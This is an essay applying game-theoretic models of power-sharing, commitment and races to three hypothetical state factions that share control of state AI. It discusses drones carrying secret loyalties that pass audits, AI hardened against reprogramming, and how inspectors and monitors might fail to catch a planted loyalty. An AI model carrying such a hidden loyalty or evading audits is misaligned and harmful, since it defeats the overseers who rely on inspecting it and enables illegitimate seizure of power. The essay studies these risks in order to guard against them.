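Suppose the interior minister could order the patrol systems to search the other factions' offices, in breach of the council's rules. The search would be worth 10 to him. The others would retaliate by shutting him out of joint decisions, and he would then lose 5 in every later year. His *discount factor* is 0.9, which means that a loss next year counts 0.9 times as much as the same loss now, and a loss the year after counts 0.81 times as much. The later losses add up to 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 45, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he doesn't order the search. If his discount factor were 0.5, the losses would add up to only 5 and he would order it. At a discount factor of two-thirds, the losses would equal the gain and he would be indifferent.

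Rivals can keep an agreement without an outside enforcer if they expect to meet again and can hurt each other when they do. Game theorists call this repeated play. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, uses it to explain why powerful politicians tolerate independent courts. In his account, competing parties use the court to enforce mutual restraint. They keep supporting it only if the political system is competitive enough, the court's doctrine is moderate, and the parties are both risk-averse and forward-looking.

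Competition matters because a party that never expects to lose has no retaliation to fear. Moderation matters because a party gains more by breaking strict rules. If the council banned the ministry from using AI for surveillance at all, the minister might gain 50 by ignoring the ban, more than the 45 he would lose through retaliation. Risk aversion matters because only a party that dislikes big swings has a reason to prefer a steady half to alternating between everything and nothing.

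The ageing president may not meet the forward-looking condition. If he expects to face only two more years of retaliation, he loses 5 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 8.6, which is less than the 10 he gains by breaking the agreement, so he breaks it. The army will long outlast him, so it might be a more reliable signatory, provided its commanders care what happens to it after they retire. A short horizon could also explain why Ecuador's president took over the Supreme Court when he was close to losing office, since a leader who may be out within months has little future cooperation to protect.

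Stephenson calls his empirical test preliminary but reports that it confirms his main hypotheses. His theory requires more than Ginsburg's, because the risk of losing power must continue after the constitution is drafted. A party might want a court at the drafting because it could lose the first election, but twenty years later it will leave that court alone only if it could still lose the next election.

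### Why turnover makes compromise easier

The same logic can sustain a compromise without a court. *A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, models two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power can choose any split it likes. But its strength rises and falls partly by chance, so it leaves something for its rival, expecting the rival to do the same later.

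The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that the governing party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last came to power. Suppose the army briefly has by far the best AI and uses its lead to win command of most of the drones. When the lead disappears, the army may keep some of what it gained until another faction takes over. So a temporary advantage could change who controls state AI for years, even if no faction breaks the agreement.

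*Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) presents a model in which parties can sustain efficient compromises under a wider range of conditions when power changes hands more often. Zhu and a co-author (2025) reach a similar result for a regime that faces repeated threats to its security. In their model, the opposition helps keep the regime going, but the incumbent is tempted not to reward it, and each new threat makes the promised reward harder to deliver. Cooperation survives in the long run only if power changes hands after a series of these threats.

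These results come from mathematical models, and real factions may be less calculating than the modeled ones. But the results all depend on the loser having a realistic chance of returning to power, which a general who captured state AI would try to eliminate.

### Allies who can remove the ruler

The three factions can't rely on regular elections, so the theory of power-sharing in dictatorships is closer to their situation. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) describes a dictator who can use his position to gain power at the expense of the ruling coalition, whose members try to deter him by threatening a coup.

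Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why an ambitious leader might want his allies to be able to punish him. He needs captains to fight for him but can pay them only after he wins, and then he won't need them again until another challenger arrives. If they expect him not to pay, they won't fight. So he benefits from a court or council where his supporters can share information about how he has treated them and punish him together.

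In Myerson's worked example, a ruler collects 90 a year, and a challenger with 30 captains arrives every five years on average. Each of the ruler's own captains needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler's position is worth 100 to him if he keeps and pays 30 captains, but 360 if he pays nobody and keeps all the revenue until the next challenger defeats him.

So the captains need more than the power to refuse to fight for him next time. Myerson calls a court with only this power a weak court, and in his example nobody would join a leader who had one. A strong court can remove the ruler as soon as he cheats, which cuts the value of cheating from 360 to zero and makes his promises credible. A right to protest or walk out of the council would likewise give the three factions little protection. They would need the power to stop a member that broke the rules before it benefited.

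Myerson finds that the members of a council of equals want a smaller group than a single leader would, because each new member reduces everyone else's share. Facing rivals with 30 captains, they would stop at 22. The group shrinks further when outside challenges are rare. Two of the three factions might likewise agree to expel the third once AI systems could do its work.

Myerson thinks supporters act together mainly because they share expectations about what a ruler may do. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, put more weight on how power is divided. In their model, a ruler needs a minimum share of a country's power to govern, and recruits allies to supply whatever he lacks. The table applies their formula to a country where governing takes 60% of the power.

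| Power the ruler controls himself | Power his allies add | Share of allies' power that must defect to remove him |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

Once the ruler controls more than 40%, everyone else together has less than 60%, so no rival coalition can replace him. He still needs allies to govern until he controls 60%.

Boix and Svolik also explain why a council helps even when allies can threaten to rebel. Allies often can't see what the ruler is doing. When he says there is nothing to share this year, they have to be ready to rebel even if he is telling the truth, because otherwise he could make the same claim every year. Regular meetings and reviews of spending let them check, so they need to rebel only when he cheats.

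A council helps hold the ruler to the bargain only if a rebellion by his allies could succeed. Suppose good years come 80% of the time, the ruler owes his allies 40% of the proceeds, and a rebellion would succeed half the time. Under Boix and Svolik's formulas, he keeps the bargain if his discount factor is at least 0.67 without a council, or about 0.63 with one. If a rebellion would succeed one time in ten, these thresholds rise to 0.91 and 0.89. If it could never succeed, he would have no reason to keep the bargain, however much a council let his allies see.

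The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, is the main historical example. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, its members decided major questions together and mostly followed its formal rules. By the time of the purges, Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The rules barely changed, but he chose who attended, when they met and what they discussed. The meetings were often late at night and unrecorded. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year and went back to fixed procedures and agendas. An AI council could also keep its rules and seats after one faction had taken real control.

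Boix and Svolik's statistics fit this account, with some gaps. Among dictators since 1950, those with legislatures lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 for those without. After Boix and Svolik allowed for other differences, the risk of a coup was about one-eighth as high where there was a legislature. They couldn't measure the balance of power directly, so they used the variety of a country's exports, reasoning that a ruler who controls one valuable product can pay subordinates instead of sharing power with allies. A dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a 1-in-8 chance of creating a legislature in a given year, compared with 1 in 28 for one whose country exported a single product. But a separate measure of dependence on oil exports showed no significant link.

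Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, because this access strengthens potential challengers and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. By this standard, a seat on the AI council would matter much less than the access that came with it. A faction that received only a monthly report could do no more than complain about a breach of the agreement, but it could act against one if its own engineers helped run the data centres.

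### What changes when AI replaces the allies

Myerson remarks that a leader who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no incentive to pay the old ones. Loyal AI would come very close to providing such recruits. A president who replaced his officers with AI systems would not need to promise the systems anything, and they would not share information about how he had treated their predecessors. In Boix and Svolik's terms, each drone unit that he alone controlled would shift some power from his allies to him. The change from 20% to just over 40% might look like a series of ordinary purchases, but nobody could remove him once it was complete.

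The winner would still depend on others for a while. AI systems need chips, electricity, repairs and updates, so the company that supplied them might become the ally he couldn't do without. This would change which factions mattered, but he would still need to share power unless the AI systems could maintain and improve themselves or he controlled the company.

Myerson's theory also suggests that the officers and engineers should insist on guarantees before the systems that will make the officers unnecessary are installed. He treats tyrants such as Stalin, who turned on their own courtiers, as exceptions, because people who had foreseen this would not have helped them to power. The people installing the systems can refuse until the work is done. Afterwards, a promise to look after them would be no more credible than the absolute ruler's promise to his captains.

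### If a breach could be permanent

In the example of the minister's search, the other factions could always retaliate. Dropping that assumption can have a large effect. The figures below illustrate this and are not estimates of real risks. All of them are relative to what a faction would get by keeping the agreement.

Breaking the agreement gains the faction *g* = 10 now. With probability *q*, the breach leads to permanent capture, which adds 20 in every later period. Otherwise the rivals recover and impose a loss of 5 in every later period. If the discount factor is *δ*, a stream of 1 in every later period is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Breaking the agreement therefore has an expected value of

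10 + [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × [20*q* − 5(1 − *q*)]

The last bracket simplifies to 25*q* − 5. With *δ* = 0.9, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is 9, so the expected value is

10 + 9 × (25*q* − 5) = 225*q* − 35

This is positive when *q* exceeds 35/225, or about 0.16. So the agreement fails even if the faction thinks the breach has only a one-in-six chance of giving it permanent control.

More patience would help up to a point. The next table gives the lowest discount factor at which the faction keeps the agreement.

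| Chance that capture is permanent (*q*) | Lowest discount factor that keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 or more | None |

At *q* = 0.20, the expected gains and losses in later periods cancel out, leaving the faction with the 10 it gained at the start. Above 0.20, a breach also brings an expected gain in later periods, so a more patient faction is more tempted to breach. This reverses Stephenson's condition that the parties should be forward-looking. A general who is thinking about the next fifty years is a dangerous partner if he might be able to stop power from changing hands, though a good one otherwise.

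The limits depend on the assumed losses and gains. If failure meant losing 20 a period instead of 5, perhaps because the factions could imprison the plotters, the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from about 0.16 to 0.47. If permanent capture added 100 a period instead of 20, the limit would fall to about 0.04. The calculation also assumes that the faction is risk-neutral and decides only once. Leaders who value safety more than additional power would need a higher *q* before they broke the agreement.

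Whether a faction keeps the agreement depends on how likely it thinks it is to make its control permanent. A general who wrongly believes he can do this will break the agreement as readily as one who is right, and the country may then go through a failed coup.

### Could AI hold the bargain itself?

If the factions wrote their agreement into state AI, the systems could enforce it without the police that a court depends on. They might go on applying it after one faction had become strong enough to ignore the others.

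Law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors set out in 2025, is one version of this idea. If the council's agreement were law, a president who wanted to break it would first have to change the law, the body that interprets it, or the AI systems.

Some harmful steps might not be illegal. Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Management rejects further ethical limits because they would harm productivity, so the system would insert a secret loyalty into the next generation of models if someone told it to. To prevent this, the law would have to explicitly forbid inserting secret loyalties before anyone gave the instruction.

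The researcher Carl Shulman raises a more basic difficulty in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and he thinks automated forces should be able to refuse them too. But he argues that this ability is useless unless the systems also defend themselves against illegal reprogramming. Without that defence, a president whose drones refused to arrest the minister could send technicians to the data centre to reprogram them overnight.

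So the systems would also have to protect the process by which people change them. This is harder to get right than refusing an order. A system that resisted all changes would be dangerous if its original instructions contained a mistake, so the systems would need to accept changes that the right people had approved and reject the rest. One approach is to give each faction a digital key and make the systems install an update only when enough factions had used their keys to approve it. That would protect the systems from a technician with a forged order, though perhaps not from a faction whose troops held the building and had months to take the hardware apart.

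Shulman wants rule changes to require broad agreement, such as a supermajority. With three factions, a two-thirds rule would let two of them rewrite the drones' instructions against the third. Unanimity would prevent this but let any one faction block an urgent repair. *The dynamics of political compromise* finds that supermajority requirements meant to restrain the party in power can lead to less compromise. One possible reason is that such rules give the parties less to fear from a breakdown in cooperation, and so less reason to avoid one. Although this result is about dividing the benefits of power rather than who may alter a weapon, it is a reason not to assume that a higher threshold is always safer.

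The systems would also need instructions for a constitutional crisis. Shulman mentions Latin American countries where the president and congress were on opposite sides, the supreme court took one side or was divided, and the army ended up choosing the winner. An automated army's choice would depend on the instructions its designers had given it for such crises. He therefore wants the factions to explore such crises together in advance and jointly approve the systems' principles. He also suggests very fast judicial review, and possibly more frequent elections if technological change speeds up enough. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that changing the election schedule in the United States would probably take a constitutional amendment.

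### What each faction would have to check

None of this reassures a faction that cannot check it. Shulman notes that AI could be more transparent than people, since its makers can inspect it and show one another how it works. But each faction would have to check the systems itself or through people it trusted, because an army, for example, would have little reason to trust a certificate from a rival ministry's laboratory.

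Its inspectors would first need to read the rules the developers gave the systems and test the systems on hard cases, including orders from the army's own commanders. They would then have to confirm that the drones in the field run the model they tested, which a digital fingerprint could show. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. The inspectors would also have to make sure that no faction was building another system elsewhere. Forethought wants AI developers to share information about how they use their computing power, which would make a large project harder to hide.

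All this would expose military secrets. An inspector from the ministry who can see how the army's drones choose targets can also learn how to defeat them. The factions might let joint teams work only inside secure rooms and report only whether a system had passed. But a faction told only that a system had passed would again have to trust someone else.

Who can start an audit matters almost as much as what the auditors see. If an audit requires a majority of the council, two factions plotting together can block it. If any member can demand one at any time, the minister could use audits to keep grounding the army's drones out of spite. Each faction could instead have a few audits a year that it need not justify, with additional audits at random times. Boix and Svolik's argument about secrecy suggests why this arrangement would be worth the trouble. An army that suspects tampering but has no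 right to an audit must either accept the danger or act on an unproven suspicion, possibly by force.

Appointing overseers raises the same difficulty. Shulman points to the US Federal Election Commission, which must include both main parties because a commission drawn from only one would be of little use in overseeing contests between them. Each of the three factions could appoint some of the inspectors. Forethought adds that governments should build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, so that overseers don't all depend on the president for their jobs.

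Such a panel may fail to agree, and the rule for deadlocks could decide which faction wins. Suppose the army's inspectors say an update is dangerous and the ministry's inspectors say it is harmless. If the systems stop until the panel agrees, any faction can disarm the state by raising an objection. If they run with the update, a faction that has tampered with it needs only to keep the panel divided. Returning to the last version that everyone approved might be better, although an enemy may know its weaknesses.

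### Secret loyalties

The most serious objection is that a secret loyalty might pass every check. Repeated play sustains an agreement because the others can see a breach and retaliate. A secretly loyal drone would follow the council's rules until breaking them would win the contest. By then the other factions might have no forces left to retaliate with.

A minister who had planted such a loyalty could vote for audits he expected his systems to pass, and his apparent good faith would make the others less careful. The separate keys for updates wouldn't stop him either, because all three factions could approve a system without knowing it was compromised.

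If the AI developer is far ahead of its overseers, the auditors may have to borrow tools from the company they are investigating. Forethought also notes that a whole AI workforce can come from a few compromised systems, so a single hidden loyalty could spread widely.

Audits would not have to be perfect to preserve the agreement. In the permanence example, suppose a faction that plants a loyalty has a 40% chance of permanent capture if nobody looks for the loyalty. Three teams of inspectors each have a 30% chance of finding it in time, and one discovery is enough to stop the attempt. If the teams' failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%. The chance of permanent capture then falls to about 14%, just below the limit of 16%, so the faction keeps the agreement. If the teams use the same methods and miss the same things, the chance of capture falls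 only to 28% and the agreement fails. If permanent capture added 100 a period instead of 20, the inspectors would have to find more than nine in ten loyalties for the agreement to hold.

Nobody knows how often auditors would catch a hidden loyalty in practice. In much of the research from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a loyalty or hidden aim into a model and asked auditors to find it. This shows which methods work on the examples researchers thought of, but not how often auditors would catch a loyalty that a leading company designed using better AI than the auditors have. Auditors also seem to need access to a model's inner workings, the kind of access that rival factions would be most reluctant to grant.

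Suspicion of a secret loyalty could cause trouble too, even if the loyalty doesn't exist, because no audit can prove that a system is clean. A nervous army might interpret an ordinary fault in the ministry's patrols as the start of a coup. It could protect itself by keeping some units free of AI and staffing them with human soldiers whose weapons nobody can control remotely. These units would give its rivals a reason to keep the agreement even if every audit had missed a secret loyalty. But they would make the army less effective against foreign enemies and would deter a coup only while human soldiers could still defeat automated ones.

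## Why confident or frightened factions race to capture AI

Audits and joint approval of updates don't help if a faction would rather fight than sign the agreement, or if it strikes before inspections begin. A faction may race to capture state AI because it is likely to win, because it wrongly thinks it is, or because it fears that a rival will move first. A larger share of control might satisfy a strong faction, and better information might correct an overconfident faction's estimate of its chances. A frightened faction needs evidence about what its rivals are doing.

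### A faction that really is stronger

Suppose the army's true chance of winning is 70%. In the first invented example, where sole control is worth 100, defeat −50, a council share 30 and the contest itself −10, the army does better by fighting whenever its chance is above 60%. At 70%, fighting is worth 45 to it on average, 15 more than its council share, and better information would only confirm this.

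The president's circle and the ministry could still offer the army more than it expects to gain by fighting. The three shares are worth 90 in total, so the other two factions could give the army 46 and keep 22 each. If each of them has a 15% chance of winning a contest, fighting is worth −37.5 to each, so they should be glad to make this offer.

A race therefore starts only if something prevents this deal. The deal may fail because command over weapons is hard to divide, or because the general doubts that the others would keep paying. He may also be unable to prove how strong he is. If his advantage is a tool that can disable the ministry's patrols, demonstrating it would show the ministry what to repair. If he only claims to have the tool, the minister may reasonably refuse to pay, since a weak general would make the same claim.

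### Several factions that each expect to win

Suppose instead that all three factions put their own chance of winning at 0.65. These beliefs add up to 1.95, but the true chances can't add up to more than 1, so at least two of the factions overestimate their chances. All three are above the threshold, so all three attack, each expecting the contest to be worth 37.5. If they are in fact equally strong, the contest is worth −10 to each, and each has given up a share worth 30.

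In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether people make this mistake. About 200 volunteers played the leaders of fictional countries that both claimed a border area with diamonds. They could bargain, spend money on their armies or attack. Before the game, the players predicted their rank among all the players. On average they placed themselves above the middle, which can't be right for a whole group, and those who expected to do best were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

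The volunteers were not generals, and they did not risk prison by playing. The link between confidence and attack is also only a correlation, so aggressive people may simply tend to be confident. But experience would do little to correct a general's estimate of his chances, because nobody has yet tried to capture a state's AI.

Being part of an organisation may make the bias worse. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) note that overconfidence seems, if anything, to be stronger in groups and states than in individuals. They also use a computer simulation of states in conflict to explore why it might persist despite causing damaging failures. Overconfidence can make a leader more ambitious and persistent, and it can frighten opponents into backing down. If promotion in an army or party works similarly, the people who reach the top will include many who took bad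 gambles and were lucky.

Better information should make this kind of race less likely. If the factions knew their real strengths, at most one could still think it had more than a 60% chance of winning. The other two would then have to decide, out of fear rather than confidence, how to respond to a rival with good reason to attack.

### Fear of moving second

A faction that knows it is weak and would be content with its share can still attack. The table shows what the interior minister can expect. The −10 is the average value of an open contest among three equal factions. The 15 is the average value if surprise raises his chance of winning from one in three to one in two.

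| The minister's choice | No rival attempts capture | A rival attempts capture |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the agreement | 30 | −50 |
| Attempt capture | 15 | −10 |

Let *q* be the chance, in the minister's opinion, that a rival will attempt capture. Complying is worth 30(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 30 − 80*q*. Attempting capture is worth 15(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 15 − 25*q*. He should comply as long as

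30 − 80*q* > 15 − 25*q*

which means that *q* must be below 15/55, or about 0.27.

A faction leader with two rivals can have reason to attack even if he suspects each of them only a little. If he thinks that each has an independent 15% chance of attempting capture, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. Attacking is then slightly better for him than complying, although he expects a payoff of only about 8 from it, compared with 30 if he could be sure that the others would comply.

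Fear can also spread. Suppose the army knows that the minister wants no more power than he has, but hears that he is nervous. It must now treat his nervousness as a danger, and its own suspicion may rise above 0.27. An overconfident faction has the same effect on its rivals. A general who thinks there is a 30% chance that the president's circle overrates itself has reason to strike first, even if he judges his own strength realistically. Popova's finding that insecure governments put more pressure on courts is at least consistent with this.

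The minister faces what game theorists call an *assurance problem*. He prefers to comply if the others do (30 against 15), and to attack if one of them attacks (−10 against −50). Reassurance is therefore enough to stop him from attacking, provided that he believes it and knows that the others are reassured too. If surprise gave him a 70% chance of winning, attacking first while the others complied would be worth 45, and he would face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which attacking is better whatever the others do. Reassurance would then fail, because he would attack even people he trusted completely.

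*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that each country would prefer to hold back if the other did. In its example, each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 89% likely to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

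This hopeful result depends on the example's assumption that a country that trusts the wrong rival loses only one unit compared with an open race. The minister loses 40, so his limit is 27% instead of 89%, and inspections would have to be much better for him.

A frightened actor may race to build AI it does not want because it fears that a rival will build it first. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that a rival will build it otherwise. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI companies and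 finds that, above a critical market size, they race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

The atomic bomb is the obvious historical case. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, by which time the original fear had gone.

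### How people behave when a rival gets ahead

Laboratory evidence on this is recent and fairly weak. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won a prize, but a winner who had taken risks could lose everything in a setback. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

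The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely, but the results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy a rival's risk-taking. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds of that player taking a risk next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just taken one.

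The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing the unsafe option. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken a risk themselves, being ahead was no longer associated with more caution. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the analysis was exploratory and doesn't isolate cause and effect. The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence for fear of falling behind. The copying result is also more useful for the three factions, because it suggests that one visible breach could lead to others among people who aren't especially drawn to risk.

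### What would calm a frightened faction

The most direct remedy is to lower *q* by letting each faction see that the others are complying. Advance notice would help with events that look like preparations for a coup. If the army tells the council on Monday that it will update 500 drones on Thursday, the ministry has less reason to panic when it does.

A faction can also tolerate more suspicion if it could survive a surprise attack. The payoff of −50 holds only if an attack on a complying faction always succeeds. Suppose the attack sometimes fails, and the council then survives and the minister keeps his share of 30. The other payoffs stay the same.

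| Chance that a surprise attack succeeds | Suspicion at which he stops complying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 50% | He complies at any level short of certainty |

The minister doesn't have to trust anyone if he thinks he could probably survive the first attack. Human units that nobody can switch off remotely, or patrol systems that automatically revert to the last version everyone approved, might do more to sustain the agreement than further promises.

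Promises might still help. Katzke and Futerman discuss conditional commitments, in which one side binds itself to cooperate if the other does. But they concede that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. A minister who expects prison or death if defeated is in much the same position.

### Striking before the balance shifts

A faction can also fear rivals it trusts today if it expects them to become much stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid, because the rising side can't commit not to use its strength later. He sees the same mechanism in some conflicts within states.

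Suppose the army has a 55% chance of winning today. Fighting is worth 22.5 to it, so it prefers its council share of 30. But the ministry's supplier is about to deliver much better models, and next year the army's chance of winning will be only 20%. If the ministry breaks the agreement then, the army's expected payoff is −30. Let *r* be the chance that the ministry breaks the agreement. Ignoring what the army earns from the council in the meantime, waiting is worth 30 − 60*r*. This is less than the 22.5 from fighting now when *r* exceeds one in eight.

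The ministry would like to offer the army an extra share to keep it from attacking, but the army needs that share next year, when the ministry will be able to take it back. The ministry therefore has to offer something it can't reclaim, such as a permanent key to the patrols' updates or a delay in the delivery until the army's own models have caught up. If the coming shift in power is too large for any such concession to offset, the army attacks a partner that has done nothing wrong and may not have planned to.

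The months before an important delivery are therefore especially dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's model of nuclear proliferation, in which a rival's estimated time to completing a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. Katzke and Futerman report that in one war game about AI races, the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. They think a leader can avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals don't understand what is coming, don't know how close it is, or believe they can win themselves. Inside a government, a leading faction would struggle to keep its rivals ignorant for long, because they all read the same budgets and hire from the same pool of engineers.

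The third requires a close race, which has dangers of its own.

### How knowledge of rivals can raise the risk

A well-known model of AI development gives a reason to doubt that openness is the best answer to both mistaken confidence and fear, though it has looked that way so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

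A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

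The table applies their formulas to two teams. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (*e*) | *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether reducing safety a little will win the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Once each team knows its own capability, weak teams reduce safety to compensate. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so the danger falls quickly as skill becomes more important. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes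 from close races, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it reduces safety to stay in front, while one with a big lead can be careful.

Compared with secrecy, openness therefore raises the risk in some rows and lowers it in others. When enmity is strong and skill matters a lot, the risk rises from 15% to 30%. When enmity is moderate and skill matters less, it falls from 56% to 42%, because weak teams that learn they can't win stop gambling.

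Emery-Xu and colleagues drop one of the model's least realistic assumptions, that the highest score always wins. In their version luck matters too, and a parameter they call *decisiveness* (*m*) sets how much. A state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

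In general, more decisive races are more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a competitor's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, open information mostly discourages weak competitors. Near the finish, when a small lead will probably decide the race, close rivals mostly learn from it that they are close.

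Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret, and no race followed. But secrecy did harm in the race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leaders boasted about their production, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

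The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, after learning that it was ahead. These figures, reported by Emery-Xu and colleagues, are evidence against their suggestion that credible disclosure might have prevented the missile race. The cases show that the model's patterns are plausible, but they don't test the model.

### Where the race models stop fitting

Both models describe developers or states that build a dangerous technology separately, and both measure the risk of an accident. If the army captured every drone in the country without a malfunction, the disaster risk in these models would be zero. The losers' misery counts as enmity, which affects how hard everyone races but is not part of the risk in the table. The increase from 15% to 30% under openness is therefore an increase in the risk of an accident, and the models do not measure the risk of capture.

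The competitors in these models can also trade safety for speed, but they can't arrest one another, cut off a rival's electricity or agree to share the prize. These limits matter most for factions that are far behind. In the models, a wide and visible gap calms the race because the laggard gives up and the leader relaxes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of such races between states, also finds that laggards hold back from risky technology, at least if they are weak or only moderately hostile. But an interior minister controls the police, and if he sees the army pulling ahead toward a victory that could be permanent, he has Powell's reason to use them while he still can.

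In both models, the factions' capabilities are independent of one another. But two factions in one state may buy from the same company, so a single new release strengthens both, and the company may know more about their relative strength than they do.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually means less danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation among companies increases both speed and risk. Inside a state, however, a merger can threaten the factions left out. If the army and the ministry merged their AI programmes, they would stop racing each other, but the president's circle would face a coalition that no longer needed it.

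Other parts of the models apply fairly well to factions. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's tests can also cause disasters. Everyone then takes more risks, because each competitor bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Three factions secretly modifying armed systems in the same cities would face a severe form of this problem.

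### What the factions should tell one another

The case for transparency has to separate information about *capability*, or how strong each competitor is, from information about *compliance*, or whether a rival is preparing to break the agreement. The race models are only about capability, because their competitors have no agreement to comply with. They therefore don't count against sharing evidence of compliance, which lowers *q* in the assurance problem.

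Whether publishing capability figures helps depends on what the factions already believe. If all three put their chance of winning at 65%, the true figures remove the reason to attack for at least two of them. If they know nothing and each assumes a one-in-three chance, none of them wants to attack, so publication can't help and may make things worse. If the figures are 70% for the army and 20% and 10% for the others, the army now has a reason to attack, and because the others know this, they have a reason to attack first. If the figures are 40%, 35% and 25%, no faction passes the 60% that would give it a reason to attack, and the council is safe, at least until one faction's supplier releases a better model.

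But inspectors can rarely learn one thing without the other. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research by Coe, Vaynman and Volpe, argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the army and the economy. They are optimistic about arms control for a superintelligence project, which would need enormous and conspicuous data centres, but they expect it to fail for AI in general. State AI is closer to the general case, since the same model may both write reports and plan patrols.

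Some checks can confirm that factions are keeping to an agreement while revealing little about their relative power. For example, a digital fingerprint can show that the army's drones run the approved model without showing how good the model is. This is harder with computing power, because a full account of who uses which data centres would show everyone not only that nobody is training a secret system, but also which faction has the most computing power.

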